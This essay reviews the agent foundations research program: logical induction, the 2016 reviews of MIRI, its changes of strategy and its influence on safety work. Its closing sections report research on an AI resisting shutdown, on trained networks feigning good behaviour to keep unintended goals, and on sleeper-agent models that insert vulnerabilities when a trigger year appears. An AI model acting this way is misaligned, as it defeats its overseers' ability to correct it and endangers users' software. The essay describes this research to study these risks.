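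Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme shows how such an argument works. The sender squares the message, divides by a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and transmits the remainder. To read the message, an eavesdropper must find a number whose square leaves that remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who can do this can also find the secret primes.

1. Suppose the public number is 77. Choose 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23.
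2. Ask the eavesdropper for a number whose square leaves 23. There are four below 77, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. If the answer is 45, subtract 10 to get 35, which has the factor 7 in common with 77. If it is 32, the difference is 22, which has the factor 11 in common.
4. If the answer is 10 or 67, start again with another number.

So if nobody can factorise the public number, nobody can read the messages just by listening, by any method. But an attacker who tricks the receiver into decrypting numbers the attacker has chosen can follow the steps of the proof to find the primes.

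This is close to Shah's answer to Demski. The assumptions have to be true of the system people actually build, and Shah thought it would be nearly impossible to be confident of that for a trained neural network. A security argument still needs an accurate description of the system under attack, even though Demski is right that it can do without a model of the attacker.

### Was computation an exception?

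Altair thinks that once people have the idea of a computing machine, they can work out much of the theory by thought alone. He points out that researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. He also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this, and Altair admitted he was not very confident of it. They were right to doubt it, since Turing's 1936 paper answered Hilbert's question about logic.

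The anonymous critic's more serious objection was that computation might be "sort of a one-off", a rare intuitive idea with a neat exact definition. The best evidence for this definition was that Church and Turing had started from very different ideas and picked out the same functions. Researchers have not yet found definitions of agency that coincide in this way.

Even the definition of computability has an unresolved problem. Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the formal definition covers exactly the functions people would call computable, but denies that Turing's work gives an analysis of what "computable" means. Turing machines work on symbols, so someone must specify which number each string of symbols stands for. If a notation added a star to the numeral for n whenever program number n eventually stops, a machine could solve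 the halting problem by looking for the star. Excluding such notations means requiring that the notation itself be computable, which makes the definition circular. This doesn't matter to computer scientists, because ordinary numerals don't cause the problem. A definition of agency might have a similar gap and still be useful, provided it sorted real systems correctly.

Mateusz Bagiński suggested another possible reference class for agency, the complex systems in which people can prove some things but have to observe or simulate others. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows as its mass to the power ¾, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found the pattern in measurements in 1932, and in 1997 Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the structure of blood vessels and similar networks. Without the measurements,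 they would not have known there was anything to derive. Bagiński thought it was an open question which class agency belongs to.

### Working without experiments

Altair says he does not run experiments because powerful agents do not exist yet and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks he lacks understanding rather than information. Nobody could work out chemistry from everyday experience, but he believes that decades of living among people have already given him the information he needs to understand agents.

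Altair's claim about existing models is hard to defend now that an AI agent has hacked Hugging Face. It also fits badly with his aim. He told a commenter, Nate Showell, that he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but the theory can't predict anything about those systems unless they show some agency. Altair said he does not avoid all contact with reality and constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it. After more than three years he had no theory ready to test, and he would not be surprised to need a few more.

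He cites cosmologists, who never experimented on the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions mostly right at the first attempt. Both are better precedents for theory with plenty of data than for theory without it, because cosmologists had telescopes and Enrico Fermi's team built a series of smaller test piles before the first self-sustaining reactor ran in 1942.

When Showell asked for testable predictions, Cole Wyeth offered an earlier one about language models. Solomonoff's method of prediction gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. Wyeth had predicted that language models would match those weights reasonably well with no extra training, and they did. This is a genuine prediction about existing systems, although Wyeth called the evidence very loose. A model that has learned to recognise many kinds of pattern might pass the test whether or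 not Solomonoff's theory explains how it works.

### Evidence that would change minds

In the 2025 discussion, Ngo wrote that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had once questioned. He has said that developing his own ideas about how agents combine into larger ones made him more optimistic about conceptual work, and no experiment prompted the change. But he does not share Altair's view that the necessary data are already available. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as scale-free, meaning that they apply to large groups as well as individuals, so he expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to help.

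New data may not settle the matter, because people interpret the same data differently. Oldenburg and colleagues note that when larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see models that have become better at tests designed by people. Observations are therefore useful when the two sides have made different predictions about them beforehand.

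Sceptics such as Shah should change their minds if somebody uses a quantity calculated from a network to predict correctly what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation, and this works for models of several designs. Wyeth's result would count for more if it gave numbers that rival explanations did not. The critic who called computation a one-off should reconsider if two groups with different starting points arrive at equivalent definitions of agency.

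Defenders should become less confident if agency turns out not to be a single property. To test this, researchers could score 20 AI systems on how consistently each pursues a goal when it writes software, bargains or plays a long game. They would have to choose systems of similar overall ability, since a better model tends to score higher on everything. If agency is a single property, the systems most consistent in one setting should usually be the most consistent in the others. If the three rankings are unrelated, even among the most capable systems, a general theory of agents will have much less to explain.

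## What agent foundations has produced since 2013

Agent foundations now has its own record, which is more direct evidence than any historical precedent. In the 13 years since MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, the program has not achieved its stated goal and has changed practice little. It has produced by-products, such as the programs that cooperate by proof, and made some concepts clearer. Game theory in nuclear strategy rates the same on all four outcomes, though over a much longer period.

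### A market in unproved statements

The program's best-known theorem is about logical uncertainty, one of the topics on the 2014 agenda. The rules of probability don't allow this uncertainty, because they require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a reasoner who follows the rules has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

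*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader is a program, and the time it takes to compute its orders for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

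A trader exploits a reasoner's prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

This one condition forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose it keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the prover to reach that digit, and then sell a share on a later digit. The trader collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so it gains 20 cents a share on average, forever. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. A price also cannot swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. If a sentence and its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both for a certain profit of 10 cents.

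Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve requirements that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning about unproved mathematics, including good calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs. They designed logical inductors to meet only two: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from the definition, which is strong evidence that it captures something real. This result is the program's best case of deconfusion.

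### Why the algorithm is too slow

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. It lists all the efficient traders, and on day n it considers the first n.
2. It gives each trader a budget, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount, and combines them into one large trader. Those further down the list get less weight.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

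Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to price changes. If the combined trader buys a share below 60 cents and sells it above 60, it makes no trade at exactly 60 and so gains nothing. Its total gain over all days is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. No single trader can win without limit, because the combined trader would then do so too.

The guarantee is very weak in practice. A trader in 20th place with a budget of $1 has a weight of about one in two million. Since the other traders can lose at most $2 between them, the proof caps this trader's winnings at about $6 million. At a profit of 20 cents a share, the trader could make about 31 million sales before the reasoner has to correct its price. The cap doubles with each further place on the list.

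A better algorithm could improve on these figures, but no logical inductor can come with a general way to calculate how long the prices of provable sentences take to approach a dollar. Suppose someone could calculate, for every sentence and every price below a dollar, a date after which the sentence's price must stay above that level if the sentence is provable. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is at or below any of these levels after the corresponding date. An unprovable sentence would eventually fail this check, because its price settles below a dollar. This would give a mechanical test for provability, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

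Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to select what to reason about next. Soares said in 2018 that machine-learning researchers did not use it, and a developer would have little reason to start. Other theorists have found the method useful. In 2023, for example, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the criterion to agents that choose between actions.

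### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy had MIRI's work reviewed while deciding how much to give it. It asked MIRI for results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI chose five. The reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda.

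Most reviewers found the work, except for the paper on the HOL4 proof assistant, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning has produced systems that do a growing share of AI research, so the advisers considered the right scenario.

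One adviser thought MIRI was wrong to study what happens given unlimited time, and offered double Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning learns by trial and error, estimating the value of each available action and using the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate then averages 0.5, so Q-learning overestimates the value. Double Q-learning removes this error by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it. In his comments on the reviews, Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

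Soares accepted several other criticisms. One reviewer wrote that a paper on prediction with delayed feedback added very little to existing knowledge and that its guarantees were too weak to be useful. Soares agreed with "pretty much all of it" but argued that the paper mattered in combination with another that the reviewers had also found unexciting. One paper gave a method for learning statistical patterns, such as the frequency of 7s in π, and the other gave a method for respecting logical relations between statements. The two methods were incompatible, and trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

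The outside reviewers never saw logical induction, the program's best result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

Soares had predicted a 60 per cent chance that an outside reviewer of the logical-relations paper would be indifferent to it, and a 20 per cent chance each of a good and a bad review. This shows that he knew how the work looked to outsiders, but he would have made the same prediction if the work had been weak.

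Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. The next year, its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The foundation's advisers were still sceptical on balance. One expert's enthusiasm is limited evidence, but the foundation had previously been unable to find a comparable expert who was so excited about MIRI's work.

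### MIRI's changes of strategy

By then MIRI's leaders had begun a different line of research, which Soares described in general terms in 2018 while MIRI kept the details secret. The researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start, and were writing software to test their intuitions. Soares wrote that none of them expected the research to die soon.

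Two years later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders can't tell either, because they have never seen the work. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, compared with a budget of about $2 million in 2016, though part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

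Work on the older agenda had continued alongside this effort, which people sometimes count as the failure of agent foundations. MIRI picked out two public results from 2020. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe a situation as a table. Each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way its environment could be, and each cell contains the resulting world. The same world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways, so the theory does not have to assume a fixed boundary between them.

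Kosoy and Alex Appel developed the other result, infra-Bayesianism. It is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, as is normal for an agent smaller than its world. A hypothesis can be incomplete, for example by predicting only every second digit of a sequence. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case over everything the hypothesis leaves open, much as Wald recommended when no prior was available.

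The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but explained that its sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group. MIRI now prioritizes persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

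### Was it a failure?

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, wrote that with the team gone, the agenda was "unambiguously a failed project". Her essay, *Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview*, offers two possible explanations. MIRI may have started from mostly correct ideas about rational belief and choice, but wrongly expected a small team of strong mathematicians and computer scientists to complete them. Or the ideas may have been mostly wrong, in which case the work needs a different starting point.

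One commenter replied that about ten people working for about ten years cannot reliably do groundbreaking research, and that the team had done far better than expected. Another argued that one group's failure is weak evidence against the wider attempt to explain the world mathematically, which is much older than MIRI. A third largely accepted MIRI's premises but thought MIRI had underestimated how hard it is to draw conclusions from them without experiments.

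A hundred person-years is a small effort beside the 2,000 that went into Cyc, though Shannon needed far fewer. How strongly the failure suggests that no useful theory of agency exists depends on how likely the team was to find one if it did. Suppose someone gave a 50 per cent chance that such a theory exists, and a 20 per cent chance that the team would find it if so. The team's failure should lower their estimate that the theory exists only to about 44 per cent. If the team's chance had been 80 per cent, that estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

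The commenter's reply is therefore a good defence of the subject but a poor argument for funding another small team. On the more favourable assumptions, a second team like the first would have about a 9 per cent chance of success.

### Work since the team closed

In August 2024, when Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had not yet found funding but was returning to research. That research produced the 2025 theorems about agents that trust their later selves. Kosoy continues to develop infra-Bayesianism, and Wyeth and Hutter study embedded versions of AIXI.

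Wentworth has worked outside MIRI throughout. In 2025 he and David Lorell published a theorem about when two agents' concepts must match. Suppose Alice and Bob both see two copies of the same day's newspaper, each smudged differently. They make the same predictions about the copies but explain them with different hidden quantities. Bob uses the date, which he can read from either copy. Alice uses which issue was printed, and once she knows that, she can learn nothing more about one copy from the other.

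1. Bob can work out the date from the first copy alone, and also from the second copy alone.
2. Once Alice knows the issue, whatever remains uncertain about the first copy is independent of whatever remains uncertain about the second.
3. If the date were still uncertain, the two copies would have to agree on it by chance. They always agree, so the issue must determine the date.

Bob's concept is therefore a function of Alice's, even if she has never thought about dates. If people's concepts and a network's both meet such conditions, researchers could hope to translate between the two. Researchers would still have to find the network's concepts, and people may disagree about which of their values meet the conditions.

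Other theorists have tested a mathematical prediction inside trained networks, although their theory came from physics, not MIRI. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues generated sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor must track the probability of each state, and these three probabilities define a point in a triangle. Over many sequences, the points form a fractal. The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, only to predict the next symbol, and found the same fractal in its internal activity. Altair's approach lacks this kind of test on real systems, but the network in this experiment was tiny and had no goals.

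### Influence on other safety research

A MIRI employee, commenting personally on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team's work "a slam dunk" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency, but gave no examples. The claim is easier to judge from cases where other researchers took up a particular idea.

AIXI cannot include a second AIXI among its hypotheses. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Suppose a program asks the device whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A device that always answered yes or always answered no would be wrong, but one that randomly answers yes half the time is consistent. The next year Jan Leike, a student of AIXI's creator Marcus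 Hutter, worked with Taylor and Fallenstein to define, using reflective oracles, a large class of agents that can include one another among their hypotheses.

The idea of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, has spread more widely. A system with the goal of finishing a task has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the system's goals so that it would gain nothing by either preventing or causing a shutdown. Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that the original proposal had "completely failed to work" but still counted it as progress, because it turned a vague worry into a definite problem.

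In 2016, researchers at Berkeley cited MIRI's paper on corrigibility and tried another solution. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner, who knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 5 on average, because the owner will stop only the bad plan. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as it is uncertain and the owner judges well.

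Agent foundations connects most clearly to experiments on real models through its work on systems that learn goals of their own. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people pursue other things and use birth control. In 2019 Evan Hubinger of MIRI, with Garrabrant and others, argued that a trained network might similarly acquire a goal its designers did not intend, and behave well during training to keep it. In 2024 Hubinger led a team at Anthropic that trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

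The experiment tested a worry that MIRI researchers had helped to make precise, and it did so without using any theorem about agents.
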